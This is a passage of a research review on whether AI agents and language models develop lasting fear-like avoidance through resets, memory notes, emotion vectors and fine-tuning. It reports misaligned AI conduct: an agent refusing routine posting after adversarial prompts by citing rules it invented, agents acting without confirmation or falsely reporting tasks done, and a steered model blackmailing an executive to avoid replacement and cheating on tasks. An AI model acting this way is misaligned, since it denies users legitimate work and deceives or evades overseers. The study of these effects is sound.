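If r is 0.1 and the fresh value is 0, a weight of 4 becomes 3.6. The method treats units whose weights have recently had small gradients as the least useful, and r is largest for them. The researchers tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot, changing the ground's friction every 20 million steps. It was the only method with no collapse in any of 15 runs of 400 million steps. When they counted only larger drops as collapses, two older reset methods had none either.

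A partial reset of this kind selects units by how much they currently contribute to learning, regardless of what they respond to. It might weaken a unit that responds only to kitchens if the robot no longer sees any. A unit that also helps the robot in other rooms would probably keep most of its weights and still contribute to the avoidance.

### Wiping the weights, the buffer, or both

None of these experiments tested a learned avoidance, so we can only infer from their results what would happen to the robot. The table applies to a robot that keeps training afterwards.

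| Weights | Buffer | Likely effect on the avoidance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | It continues while training keeps reusing the burn | Lipton and colleagues saw avoidance fade as disasters became rare in the buffer |
| Wiped | Kept | It disappears, then returns if the buffer holds the burn and too few safe visits | Nikishin and colleagues tested this reset on movement and games; the return of avoidance is an inference |
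| Kept | Wiped | It remains at first and may later fade or drift | An inference; Nikishin and colleagues did not test this combination |
| Wiped | Wiped | It disappears along with the robot's skills, and the robot may burn itself again | Nikishin and colleagues found near-total relearning in DrQ, but reset only its last layers |

The second row is the most likely to mislead the robot's makers. Suppose the buffer holds three visits to a kitchen, with rewards of +10, +10 and −50. A full reset erases the robot's estimate of that kitchen, but retraining on the same records brings the estimate back to their average, −10, and the robot avoids the kitchen again. Four more records of safe visits, at +10 each, would raise the average to 10 ÷ 7 = 1.4, and the robot would then enter. The reset helps only if the old network could no longer learn from the new records, because otherwise it would reach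 the same estimate without a reset.

*Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design* (2025) likens training after a full reset to learning from an existing dataset, except that the agent also keeps collecting experience. That could matter for avoidance, because the robot may enter some kitchens and record safe visits before retraining rebuilds the response. It may also burn itself again. The two-network method would reduce this risk, because the reset network doesn't act until it has trained. But it would also remove the chance to gather new evidence, because if the acting network avoids kitchens, the reset network trains on experience that lacks those visits too.

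A partial reset can leave some of the response behind in the layers it spares. Suppose the robot's early layers produce nearly the same internal pattern for every kitchen. Fresh last layers would start without the avoidance, but one record of the burn could teach them to avoid all kitchens again. Indirect support for this idea comes from SPR, where resetting the whole network did noticeably more harm than resetting its last layer, so the early layers must have kept useful knowledge through the smaller reset. Whether they can keep a threat-related response in the same way is untested. Leem and colleagues froze the main visual network in their conditioning experiment, so the learned response had to be in the later layers, and resetting those would probably have removed it.

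### Why a language model is different

A language model doesn't retrieve its training data when it answers. If a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 refusals and later deletes the file, the model will refuse exactly as before unless the developer retrains it without those refusals. The robot's avoidance might fade after its buffer was wiped because the robot keeps training, unlike a released model.

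Some language models are trained with a replay buffer. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that stores whole episodes, including the prompt, the model's replies and the results of its actions. Episodes lose priority as they age, and those with the lowest priority are discarded when the buffer is full. A false refusal in such a buffer could affect many training updates. Deleting the buffer after training has no effect on the model, whereas deleting the notes that an agent loads at the start of each session can change its next reply.

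Fully resetting the weights would also do much more damage to a language model, because it would remove the model's ability to use language. Relearning that would take far more than a few thousand steps. A developer who saved a copy before fine-tuning can restore that copy instead, but this loses everything the model has learned since. If the response came from the original training, there may be no earlier copy that has the model's abilities without the response.

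## Can an agent learn lasting avoidance without any change to its weights?

An agent built on a language model can keep avoiding something, without any change to its weights, for as long as its software keeps showing it the same text. The avoidance is an in-context state, but it can look permanent to the agent's owner because the software recreates it at the start of every session. Experiments from 2026 show that a single saved note can change what an agent does in later sessions on unrelated tasks. However, most of the failures in those experiments came from agents acting too freely, and the most striking report of a recurring refusal describes only one agent and has no control condition.

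### How a response outlives its session

A language model retains nothing between sessions on its own, so developers give agents an external memory. The simplest kind is a transcript of what the agent did and saw. The agent can also write a note about a session, draw a general rule from several transcripts, or save a procedure as a reusable script, often called a skill. When the agent starts a new task, the software adds all of this text, or only the entries that resemble the task, before the task description.

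*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) used a typical setup. In the first session, the model had a tool for editing a file called MEMORY.md and a reminder to keep notes there about the user. In the next session, the model received the file's contents in a message before the task, with a line explaining that the software loads the file every time. It no longer had the memory tool, so it could not correct the note. If the household robot kept the note "Avoid kitchens" in such a file, it would enter kitchens again in any session that started without the file.

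An agent can make a lesson too broad when it writes the lesson down or when it reads it later. Suppose the robot needs to turn back from a kitchen only when the hot plate is on. If it writes "turn back at kitchens" instead of "turn back if the hot plate is on", the note leaves out the condition. A robot that follows this note turns back unnecessarily whenever the hot plate is off, which is 95 per cent of visits if the hot plate is on for one visit in 20. If the note includes the condition and the robot still turns back when the hot plate is off, the robot is overgeneralising as it reads.

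A faulty note can also produce its own replacements. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. The note shapes what the agent does, the software stores a record of it, and the agent later draws a new note with the same error from that record. For one round of note-writing, the chance that this happens and the new note stays in memory is

q × α × η

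Here q is the chance that the agent is working from records made under a faulty note, α is the chance that the new note is then faulty too, and η is the chance that the software keeps it. If these are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, one round in ten adds a faulty descendant. Deleting the original note leaves its descendants and the old records in place.

The evidence for this cycle is still weak. In most of the six settings, notes with a faulty ancestor were more often faulty, and the largest gap was 55 percentage points. But Wang and colleagues counted a note as faulty if agents did worse on the tasks where they had retrieved it, so some notes may have been counted as faulty only because they were retrieved on harder tasks. An avoidance note might be especially likely to lead to more notes like it, because a robot that turns back at every door leaves only records of turning back. This would be a written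 version of the hot stove effect, but the study did not test it.

### A refusal that returned after five hours

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance, describes a March 2026 case in which an agent stopped doing part of its job after a security test. Through its normal channel, the agent received 18 adversarial prompts, which are messages designed to make a model misbehave. It then refused its routine posting duty, citing approval rules it had invented. It recovered when it saw a report it had written earlier, but relapsed about five hours later.

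The paper interprets this as a lasting effect of the testing and cites the agent's own diagnosis of the cause as unprompted support. The sequence resembles a fear-like response, since the agent avoided a harmless task after a bad experience, recovered briefly, and then became avoidant again.

History carried over in the agent's context could explain all of this without any change to its weights. If the adversarial prompts, or notes about them, were still in the context, the agent was reading about an attack each time it decided whether to post. The earlier report would have countered that text, and the refusal could have returned once the report dropped out of the context or newer material outweighed it. The invented rules could also have helped sustain the refusal, since an agent that rereads its own statement that posts need approval has a reason to wait for approval.

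The self-diagnosis adds very little, because the operator had already named the testing as the cause. A language model can later repeat an explanation it has read, even without being asked, so its agreement is not independent evidence.

It is also unclear how unreasonable the refusal was. An agent that has just received 18 manipulative messages through its normal channel has some reason to distrust that channel. The refusal would be a clear case of overgeneralisation only if the agent could reliably tell the tests from its real instructions.

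The case involved one agent and no control, so the result could even be due to chance. A better test would send the 18 prompts to many copies of the agent and 18 ordinary messages to many others, then restart every copy both with and without its saved history. The case is a good reason to look for persistent refusals in agents, but without such a test it is weak evidence about what causes them.

### Rules drawn from failure

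*More Memory, Worse Agents* provides a more controlled example of an agent turning bad outcomes into warnings. Wang and colleagues built a memory that keeps records of past attempts and chooses one of four ways to use them for each new task. One way is to give a language model up to five records of failed attempts at similar tasks, plus a success for contrast if available, and ask it for rules of the form "do NOT do X because Y". The agent reads these rules during the task, and the program then discards them.

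The researchers illustrate this with an invented example in which an agent must heat an egg and put it on the dining table. In earlier attempts it had tried to heat a tomato that it wasn't holding, put a potato on the table before heating it, and run out of steps while searching cupboards for the microwave. The resulting rules are to hold the food first, not to put it on the table before heating it, and to go straight to the microwave. These rules suit the egg task, but an agent that kept the second one might hesitate if a later task required putting a cold tomato on the table.

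Keeping such guidance lowered success. The researchers tested two models in simulated household chores and online shopping, comparing agents that discarded all their guidance after each task with agents that stored it for later. On the chores, Llama 4 Scout completed 54.7 per cent of new tasks when it discarded the guidance and 26.7 per cent when it kept it. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 96.0 and 92.7 per cent, respectively. Discarding the guidance also improved results on the shopping tasks, by 12.3 points for Llama and 6.7 for Qwen.

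These figures don't show that the agents became too cautious, because the researchers measured only whether the agent finished the task, and the stored guidance also included strategies and patterns from successful attempts. Avoidance rules were one of the available methods, and agents chose them for 14 to 29 per cent of tasks. When the researchers made Qwen use them every time, it did worse than when it could choose.

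Adding general lessons to an agent's memory produced one result that looks a little like giving up. In a simulated science laboratory, an agent running on Llama called the model an average of 5.25 times per task and completed 20.0 per cent of the tasks when its memory held only transcripts. When the memory also held general lessons, it averaged 1.15 calls and completed 7.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues say this is consistent with early termination but does not establish the cause. With lessons alone, the runs were almost as short, at 1.33 calls, but the agent completed 18.9 per cent of the tasks. Short runs alone therefore don't explain the low completion rate, and they are not enough to show avoidance.

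### When a note makes an agent too critical

Liang and colleagues provide the closest controlled evidence of an overgeneralised threat response. In their experiment, a user described a setback caused by feedback that had let mistakes through, such as a failed exam or a report approved without checking. The user was frustrated at having been reassured instead of corrected. Five Claude models from Anthropic each wrote ten notes after such conversations, and new sessions then loaded one note each.

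With these notes, the models reported flaws that weren't there. The researchers gave them 40 arguments that two separate models had judged sound. Without the notes, each model reported flaws in at most 4 per cent of the arguments. With them, the rate rose to 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 61 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 54 per cent for Claude Fable 5. All five models also gave lower grades to fully correct mathematical proofs. GPT-5.6, from OpenAI, moved in the same direction but only slightly.

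The effect depended on what the note said. After complaints about lenient feedback, the models chose the user's own poem less often, even when it was the stronger of two. Notes that followed a request for kindness had the opposite effect, and the models chose the user's poem more often even when it was the weaker one. At least nine in ten of the notes about lenient feedback contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work, so one complaint had usually become a standing instruction.

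A single conversation about a bad outcome produced a reaction with several parts of a fear-like response. It spread to harmless cases and appeared in a new session without any training. But the models still did the task, judging it too harshly rather than avoiding it. They had also only read about the bad outcome, so in Schulz and Scheuber's terms, they acquired the state through description and not through consequences.

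### When memory makes agents too bold

Other notes made the same models act with too little caution. In another of Liang and colleagues' experiments, a user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note. In later sessions, it faced simulated tasks with much higher stakes, each with a problem it should have noticed and raised with the user before acting. The table gives the percentage of runs in which it acted without asking, for 100 everyday tasks outside coding.

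| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | under 1 | 34 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | under 1 | 23 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11 | 14 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 17 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

A transcript records exactly what the user allowed, so the rise in the transcript column must come from how the models applied that permission. For three of the models, writing a note made the results much worse. Raters judged 93 per cent of 599 notes to be broader than the user's instruction. One note read: "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". An agent can therefore apply caution too narrowly as well as too broadly, depending on what it remembers.

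Success can also remove an agent's caution. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models use simple calendar, task-list and mail services, then changed one detail of a service without announcing it. For example, the calendar began to read participants' names from a field called "guests" instead of "attendees". It still accepted the old field but ignored it, so an agent that used the old name created an event with nobody invited.

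When the documentation was complete, agents new to the service succeeded in 88 to 100 per cent of tasks, depending on the type of change. Agents that had done one task before the change succeeded in 26 to 49 per cent. They consulted the documentation before acting in at most 6 per cent of runs, and in 347 of 348 failures they told the user the task was done. With ten earlier tasks in the conversation instead of one, success fell from 46 to 26 per cent.

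The problem also persisted in new sessions. The researchers stored the earlier experience as a memory file, as retrieved notes, or as a skill with a note. They compared agents whose stored experience was still correct with agents whose experience was outdated. Outdated experience lowered success by 20 to 30 percentage points in all three designs, and by 53 points when the earlier task was still in the conversation.

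These agents repeated an action that no longer worked, whereas a fearful agent would refuse one that had become safe. Both behaviors outlast the conditions that produced them, but an agent that posts is more likely to find its mistake, because it leaves a stored result it can inspect and an agent that refuses does not. Xu and colleagues saw 97 runs in which an agent used the old method and then checked what the service had stored, and the agent corrected itself in 94 of them.

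### How rewriting damages a memory

An agent's memory can become faulty even if every experience in it was useful. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, started with 19 puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, all of which GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. They gave the model the correct solutions one at a time and had it update a set of written lessons after each. After ten rounds, the model solved only about half of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19.

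Each rewrite loses information. The model merged lessons from different kinds of puzzle and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and later rewrites built on those errors. Over several updates, the same process could turn "the plate in that kitchen was hot" into "kitchens are dangerous", even without another accident.

To find out which part of the updating did the damage, the researchers removed one part at a time.

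| What each update could do | Puzzles solved (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Add or delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0 |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keep the original records and write no lessons | 76.6 |

More capable agents had the same problem. Four recent models, each with full control over its own memory, improved with experience at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 rose from 78 to 80 per cent, then fell to 68 per cent by step 400. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28 to 40 per cent, then fell to 18 per cent.

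Most of these failures were wrong answers, which are neither avoidance nor recklessness. One shopping agent came closer to hesitation when a faulty procedure in its memory made it keep clicking to the next page of results instead of buying anything. Removing the procedure raised the agent's success rate, which shows that a single stored entry can impair an agent's performance. However, the procedure came from faulty summarising rather than a bad outcome.

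### Which repairs have researchers tested?

Deleting a note works as a repair if someone can find the right one. The shopping agent improved after a single deletion. In the puzzle experiment, agents that could add and delete lessons solved 14 percentage points more of the puzzles than agents that could see old lessons but only add new ones.

Automatic deletion has a weaker record. Wang and colleagues tested a system that regularly removed the least successful fifth of its well-used skills. In six comparisons with a memory of stored lessons, it did better in one, the same in one and worse in four. The system also retrieved and wrote its skills differently, so deletion may not explain the worse results. Having GPT-5.5 screen each new skill before storage worked better in a shopping test, raising success from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent. But when the researchers added the approved skills to an agent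 that normally discarded its guidance, its success fell from 56.0 to 44.0 per cent.

Letting notes expire is less well tested. In the closest experiment, older results counted for less when an agent chose how to use its records. Halving a result's weight after about 350 newer results gave Qwen 96.0 per cent success on household chores, compared with 88.7 per cent with no reduction. Halving it after about 70 gave 87.3 per cent. The experiment did not test deleting old notes, and an expiry date would remove good warnings as well as bad ones.

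The best-supported approach is to store facts instead of rules. The robot would save "the left plate was on and the gripper touched it" and draw conclusions from that record only when it needs them. Wang and colleagues compared agents across nine combinations of model and task. Agents that kept only records and wrote temporary guidance when needed averaged 59.9 per cent success, compared with 53.5 per cent for those that used records with no added guidance and 49.0 per cent for those that stored their lessons. Original records also did best in the puzzle experiment.

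Original records are not always safer than notes, though. In *Experience Rot*, the full earlier conversation did more harm than a memory file, perhaps because it gave agents an exact action to copy. The robot may likewise conclude again from a record of one burn that it should avoid kitchens, particularly if it has no records of safe visits. The records also keep growing, so an agent must eventually select or summarise them.

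Agents often ignore the recorded scope of a lesson. In Liang and colleagues' study, permission notes that raters judged relatively narrow still led to unsafe action in 79 per cent of runs, compared with 86 per cent for the broadest. The agents wrote these notes themselves, so the comparison doesn't show what a carefully worded limit would do. Xu and colleagues tested a label directly by adding the service's version to the memory file, which reduced the loss from outdated experience only from 27 to 20 percentage points.

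Making the agent check its memory against the world worked much better. When Xu and colleagues told agents to look at the stored result and correct any mismatch before reporting success, the success rate rose from 46 to 91 per cent with complete documentation and from 23 to 69 per cent with incomplete documentation. However, the agents needed more than twice as many calls to the model. Telling agents to read the documentation raised success to 99 per cent when the instruction came with the request and the documentation contained the answer. Putting the same instruction in the agents' general instructions lowered success to 29 per cent, because the agents followed it only in the first task.

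An agent that avoids an action would need a different version of this check, because it has to take the action before there is a result to look at. The robot's makers could have it enter one kitchen under supervision and save the record. For the agent that refused to post, the operator could first confirm which approval rules exist, then have it publish a harmless post and record the outcome. These suggestions follow from the experiments on outdated actions, which did not test them on refusals.

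A company could tackle the problem earlier by sending adversarial prompts to a copy of the agent with a separate memory and deleting that memory afterwards. The working agent then never reads those prompts, so any refusal it later develops must have another cause. The Cloud Security Alliance case gives a reason to do this but doesn't show how well it works, because no comparison agent received the same prompts with a separate memory. The copy should start with the working agent's notes, since an agent with an empty memory may respond differently to the same attack.

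## Do language models carry fear-like responses from their training?

Language models have internal patterns of activity that correspond to fear, and similar patterns for other emotions can change what a model does. Models seem to acquire these patterns mainly by learning to predict human writing. Researchers have fine-tuned models to interpret ordinary situations as threatening. There is much less evidence that bad outcomes during normal training have left a language model with a lasting fear-like response to any particular cue.

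### Finding a pattern for "afraid"

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic. They started with 171 words, including "afraid", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity. They averaged this over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should have been clear, and then over all the stories for that emotion. The result for each word is an emotion vector:

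emotion vector = average activity for this emotion − average activity across all the emotions

A vector is a list of numbers that gives a direction in the model's internal activity. Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers. If they averaged 5 and 2 in the "afraid" stories, and 3 and 2 across all the emotions, the "afraid" vector would be (2, 0). Subtracting the overall average removes what the stories have in common. The researchers also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text. They could then measure how strongly the model's activity on any new text pointed along each vector.

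The "afraid" vector was active when a user reported that someone was breaking into their flat and their phone was nearly dead, although the message didn't name the emotion. To check that the vector wasn't just reacting to alarming words, the researchers changed only the dose in a message from a user who had taken Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active just before the model's reply.

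In another version, the user felt great, had no pain left, and wanted more of the drug. The closely related "terrified" vector was still more active at a dose of 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000. The difference appeared mainly in the later layers, where the model had combined the number with the rest of the message. The vector's activity therefore reflected the danger of the situation rather than the user's mood.

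These are sensible reactions to real danger, so they don't show overgeneralisation. They also seem brief. The vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. When Claude writes a story, for example, they follow the character's emotions for a while.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a pattern that would stay active for as long as a speaker was in an emotional state, even if the speaker hid it or talked about something else. They trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions the speaker had. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it was right 39 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the test dialogues. If the model does track an emotional state through a conversation,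 it may do so less directly, by looking back at earlier text when needed.

A fear-like response held in the weights would only need a learned link between a cue and the "afraid" pattern. The pattern wouldn't have to be active all the time. The household robot's network could show no sign of fear in the hall and react only at the kitchen door.

### How the patterns affect behaviour

The researchers tested whether the vectors influence behaviour by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activity, or subtracting it, while the model runs. In one experiment, the model chose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and the researchers used its choices to score the activities with Elo, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "hostile" vector while the model read half of the activities lowered the scores of those activities by an average of 303 points. On the usual Elo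 scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time over some alternative would now be chosen about 15 per cent of the time. Adding "blissful" raised the scores by 212 points, which would increase that rate from 50 to about 77 per cent.

This is the closest the study comes to showing avoidance, because an internal pattern made the model reject an activity it would otherwise have chosen. However, the model only stated preferences and didn't have to carry out any of the activities.

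Steering also had large effects on harmful behaviour. In one simulated test, the model worked as a company's email assistant. It read that it would soon be replaced, and that the executive in charge of replacing it was having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. Without steering, the early version blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72 per cent, and subtracting the same amount of the "calm" vector raised it to 66 per cent. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" reduced it to zero. In a set of impossible programming tasks, the rate of cheating was about 5 per cent with "desperate" strongly subtracted and about 70 per cent with it strongly added.

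The results for fear itself are more limited. Adding the "afraid" pattern made the model harsher towards users with unlikely beliefs, such as one who claimed to predict disasters by painting them. Subtracting the "nervous" pattern increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral doubts about it. Some patterns related to fear may therefore restrain a model, much as moderate caution protects an agent in a dangerous grid.

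None of these experiments tested whether the "afraid" vector makes a model refuse harmless requests. Sofroniew and colleagues cite work by Zou and colleagues in which steering with emotion directions changed how often a model refused. But a refusal doesn't have to involve fear. The "angry" vector rose as Claude considered a user's request for help getting young people on low incomes to spend more on a game with gambling features.

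A model's writing also doesn't reliably show these patterns. In one programming task, the model cheated 30 per cent of the time without steering and every time when researchers steered it with the "desperate" pattern. Yet the example they published from the steered runs reads as calm and methodical.

### What later training changed

The emotion vectors probably come mostly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. A model has to represent fear in some way to predict what a frightened character will do next. The same vectors respond to the emotions of users, fictional characters and the assistant, which supports this explanation.

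Sofroniew and colleagues compared a model before and after post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers teach it to act as a helpful assistant. They gave both versions the same prompts and measured their activity just before they replied. Post-training increased the activity of vectors such as "brooding", "vulnerable" and "gloomy", and reduced that of "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". When a user asked how it felt about Anthropic withdrawing it from service, the earlier version replied that it had no strong fear of being shut down, while the later one replied that there was "something unsettling about obsolescence".

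This looks more like a general change of tone than a learned reaction to a cue. The changes on emotionally difficult prompts were somewhat larger than those on neutral questions, but the two correlated closely (0.90). A fear-like response should appear much more strongly with its own cue. The comparison also covers all of post-training, so it can't link the change to any one training event. It also assumes that each vector means the same thing before and after post-training, which the researchers think is likely but did not test directly.

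They also searched records of the reinforcement-learning tasks used to train the model. Most of the strong emotional activity came from role-play or emotional text in the prompt, but some was a response to problems with the task. "Panicked" was active when a software interface froze, or when the model couldn't find a user account it had to change. "Unsettled", "paranoid" and "hysterical" were active when the model checked its answer over and over. In one case, it kept announcing that its final answer was 22 words and then looking at the image again.

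These records show that patterns related to fear can be active while training is changing the weights. They don't show that training tied the patterns to frozen interfaces or difficult counts, because a model could react this way after reading about frustrated people. A better test would compare copies of the model saved before and after training on those tasks. It would be evidence of a learned fear-like response if the later copy also reacted to interfaces that worked normally and started avoiding them.

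Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their findings do not imply that the model feels anything, and that its "functional emotions" may work very differently from human ones. They also don't claim that emotions have a special status inside the model, since the same method could probably find patterns for hunger or soreness. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, warns that if developers train a model to stop expressing emotions, the internal patterns may remain and the model may learn to hide them. This concern is plausible, but the study did not test it.

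### Models that describe their training as an injury

Some models will describe their training as traumatic. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients. They asked questions written for human clients about early years, fears and failures, and reassured each model that it could trust its therapist. They then gave the models psychological questionnaires.

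Gemini compared reinforcement learning to having strict parents and claimed that it had "learned to fear the loss function". It attributed a phobia of making mistakes to a public error about the James Webb telescope. Its statement "I would rather be useless than be wrong" closely fits the definition of overgeneralised avoidance. Grok described its fine-tuning as the source of a lasting caution. The researchers had not suggested any of these accounts. Anthropic's Claude refused to take the role of client.

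The scores depended heavily on how the researchers asked the questions. One version of ChatGPT scored 12 out of 21 on an anxiety questionnaire, which counts as moderate anxiety in a person, when the researchers gave it one question at a time. It scored 0 when they gave it the whole questionnaire at once. ChatGPT and Grok often recognised the complete questionnaires and gave answers that indicated few symptoms. Gemini's most capable version scored high both ways, at 15 and 19.

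In the December 2025 version of their paper, Khadangi and colleagues went further than their evidence supported when they argued that these responses "go beyond role-play" and that the models seemed to have internalised a picture of themselves as distressed. They had given the models the role of client, and each answer stayed in the context and could shape the next one. The telescope error was also in the news, so Gemini could have learned about it from text without any memory of its own training.

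A later version of the paper tests these objections in 525 new sessions. The researchers counted 11 recurring themes in the models' answers, such as punishment, replacement and constant vigilance. In one experiment, they framed the conversation either as therapy or as an ordinary interview about the model's life. The therapy framing raised the overall theme score by half a standard deviation, and by about 1.3 standard deviations in ChatGPT. Gemini produced far fewer of the themes when the interviewer was warm rather than neutral.

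But the stories did not depend on a long conversation. When the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation, the models' overall theme score was still 96 per cent of the score with the full history. The history mainly affected how the number of themes changed from question to question. The number rose slowly when earlier answers stayed in the context and fell slowly when they did not.

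Correcting the models had little effect. In some sessions, the researchers interrupted after the fifth question to replace the emotional story with a technical account of training. This did not measurably reduce the themes, though the correction itself mentioned punishment and training, which may have kept those subjects in the answers. Telling the models not to treat their earlier answers as real memories worked better, reducing the themes by about 0.7 per answer for the rest of the session. Most of that reduction came from Gemini, and whole-session totals did not clearly differ from those of uninterrupted sessions.

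The tendency to tell these stories persists after a fresh start, so the weights must contribute to it, even if the framing strongly influences how it appears. The stories could still be inaccurate, because a model that has read about both psychotherapy and the training of language models could combine the two without having been harmed by its training. The later version leaves open whether the models have autobiographical memory. Some of the themes, such as constraints and descriptions of training, could also appear in a calm answer. The interviews recorded only what the models wrote about themselves, so to find out whether Gemini really would rather be useless than wrong, researchers would have to count how often it withholds answers that it could give correctly.

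### Anxiety scores that other models can predict

Questionnaires have a similar problem when a model's distress comes from a prompt. Ben-Zion and colleagues, whose upsetting stories raised GPT-4's anxiety score, also tried following the story with a relaxation text. The score fell part of the way back, which they took as a sign that the exercise had worked. Schulz and Scheuber offer a simpler explanation, which they call extrapolation. GPT-4 may just have given the answers that usually follow such texts in its training data.

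They tested this idea by asking other models to predict how a healthy adult would score on the questionnaire after reading the texts. The models were given the texts and a description of the questionnaire. Three models from developers other than OpenAI correctly predicted the direction and approximate size of both the rise and the fall, and none reported knowing the original study. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a model in an anxiety-like state from one that is predicting how people behave, since both would give the same answers.

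Two results did not match the forecasts. In the original study, a vacuum-cleaner manual had also lowered GPT-4's score, but it did not have this effect when Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment on four newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score consistently fell further after the relaxation texts than any model had predicted. Schulz and Scheuber consider this drop a good starting point for studying the model's internal activity, but not in itself evidence of anxiety.

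In a separate study by Wekenborg and colleagues, a mindfulness exercise lowered language models' ratings of their own negative emotions, but it also cut the ratings by more than half in models that had not been given anything upsetting to read. A lower score after a calming text is therefore weak evidence that the text relieved anything.

### Training a model to be withdrawn or suspicious

The anxiety in those experiments came only from the context. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) deliberately trained disorder-like tendencies into the weights. They used a language model to write 1,000 everyday situations for each of two conditions, depression and paranoia. Each situation had two healthy and two unhealthy possible responses. An unhealthy response might be to stay home from a party for fear of "bring[ing]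 everyone down", or to close the blinds at once because a neighbour glanced at the house.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B to choose an unhealthy response every time. The models produced only a number from 1 to 4, so they got no practice in writing gloomy or suspicious text. Training went through the examples three times, in about 375 steps. Comparison models were trained to choose the healthy responses.

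The effects extended well beyond the choices. When Llama completed the sentence "I feel", the healthy version's most likely next word was "grateful", with a probability of 40 per cent. In the depressed version, the most likely words were "tired", "sad" and "nothing". The paranoid version gave threatening interpretations of ambiguous events a probability of 89 per cent, compared with 18 per cent in the healthy version.

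The researchers also trained two versions of Qwen as controls, one to choose at random and the other to choose negative responses that did not come from either diagnosis. The table gives the average probability that each version assigned to the unhealthy answers on a depression questionnaire and a paranoia questionnaire.

| What Qwen learned to choose | Depressed answers (per cent) | Paranoid answers (per cent) |
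|---|---|---|
| Healthy responses | 13 | 15 |
| Depressed responses | 88 | 26 |
| Paranoid responses | 23 | 92 |
| Random responses | 32 | 36 |
| Generally negative responses | 82 | 66 |

The paranoid training had a fairly specific effect, raising the paranoia score well above that of the generally negative version while leaving the depression score low. The depressed training's effect was less clearly specific, because the generally negative training produced almost as high a depression score. In Llama, the depressed training also affected unemotional text, shifting the predicted words in factual sentences such as "The capital of France is" about two-thirds as much as in sentences about the self.

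Milano and Marocco argue that training on behaviour alone produced the matching emotional language. However, the models read all four responses before choosing, and many of the unhealthy ones expressed self-blame or suspicion. The training task also told the models to select the unhealthy option. In Schulz and Scheuber's terms, the state entered by description. Milano and Marocco asked the original Qwen to "act paranoid", and it mixed paranoid statements with reminders that it was an AI. But they did not test a told copy, an untrained copy that only reads the training material, so they can't tell how much of the change a description alone would produce.

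This is nevertheless some of the best evidence that fine-tuning can create a threat-related response that spreads to harmless cases. The paranoid models interpreted ambiguous situations as dangerous without being instructed to. However, they were trained on 1,000 examples rather than a single event, and the tests measured interpretations and questionnaire answers, not behavior on real tasks. Milano and Marocco did not test how long the tendencies last or whether further training could reverse them. They froze the original weights and trained a small set of additional ones, so deleting the additional weights would restore the original model, unless a developer had merged the two sets without keeping a copy.

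### An audit of 43 studies

Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or produce comparable states in them. They judged each study by three criteria to determine when we can learn something about a human disorder from such work.

To meet the cause criterion, a study has to show that the machine changed and that its history caused the change, ideally by comparing it with an identical copy used as a control. The study also has to show whether an ability or a disposition changed, and whether the change survives a fresh start.

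The alternatives criterion requires researchers to rule out explanations that involve no process shared with people. The most important is extrapolation from the training text, which researchers can test for with a forecast if the state is in the context, or a told copy if it is in the weights. Other explanations include general damage to the network, a biased automatic judge, and a character the model learned from fiction.

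The correspondence criterion requires the machine's behaviour to match one theory of the human process better than it matches rival theories. Schulz and Scheuber illustrate this with learned helplessness. Dogs given shocks they couldn't control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. One theory was that the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. Another was that passivity is the normal response to prolonged shock, and that animals with control learn to suppress it. Both theories predicted the same behaviour, so for decades further shock experiments could not show which was right.

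An experiment on rats distinguished between the two theories. Amat and colleagues let rats end their shocks by turning a wheel, while silencing the brain region thought to suppress passivity. The rats still learned to use the wheel, but in a new task the next day they were as passive as rats that had never had any control. This supported the second theory. To show that a network has a human-like phobia, researchers would need a similar test, on which different theories of phobia make different predictions.

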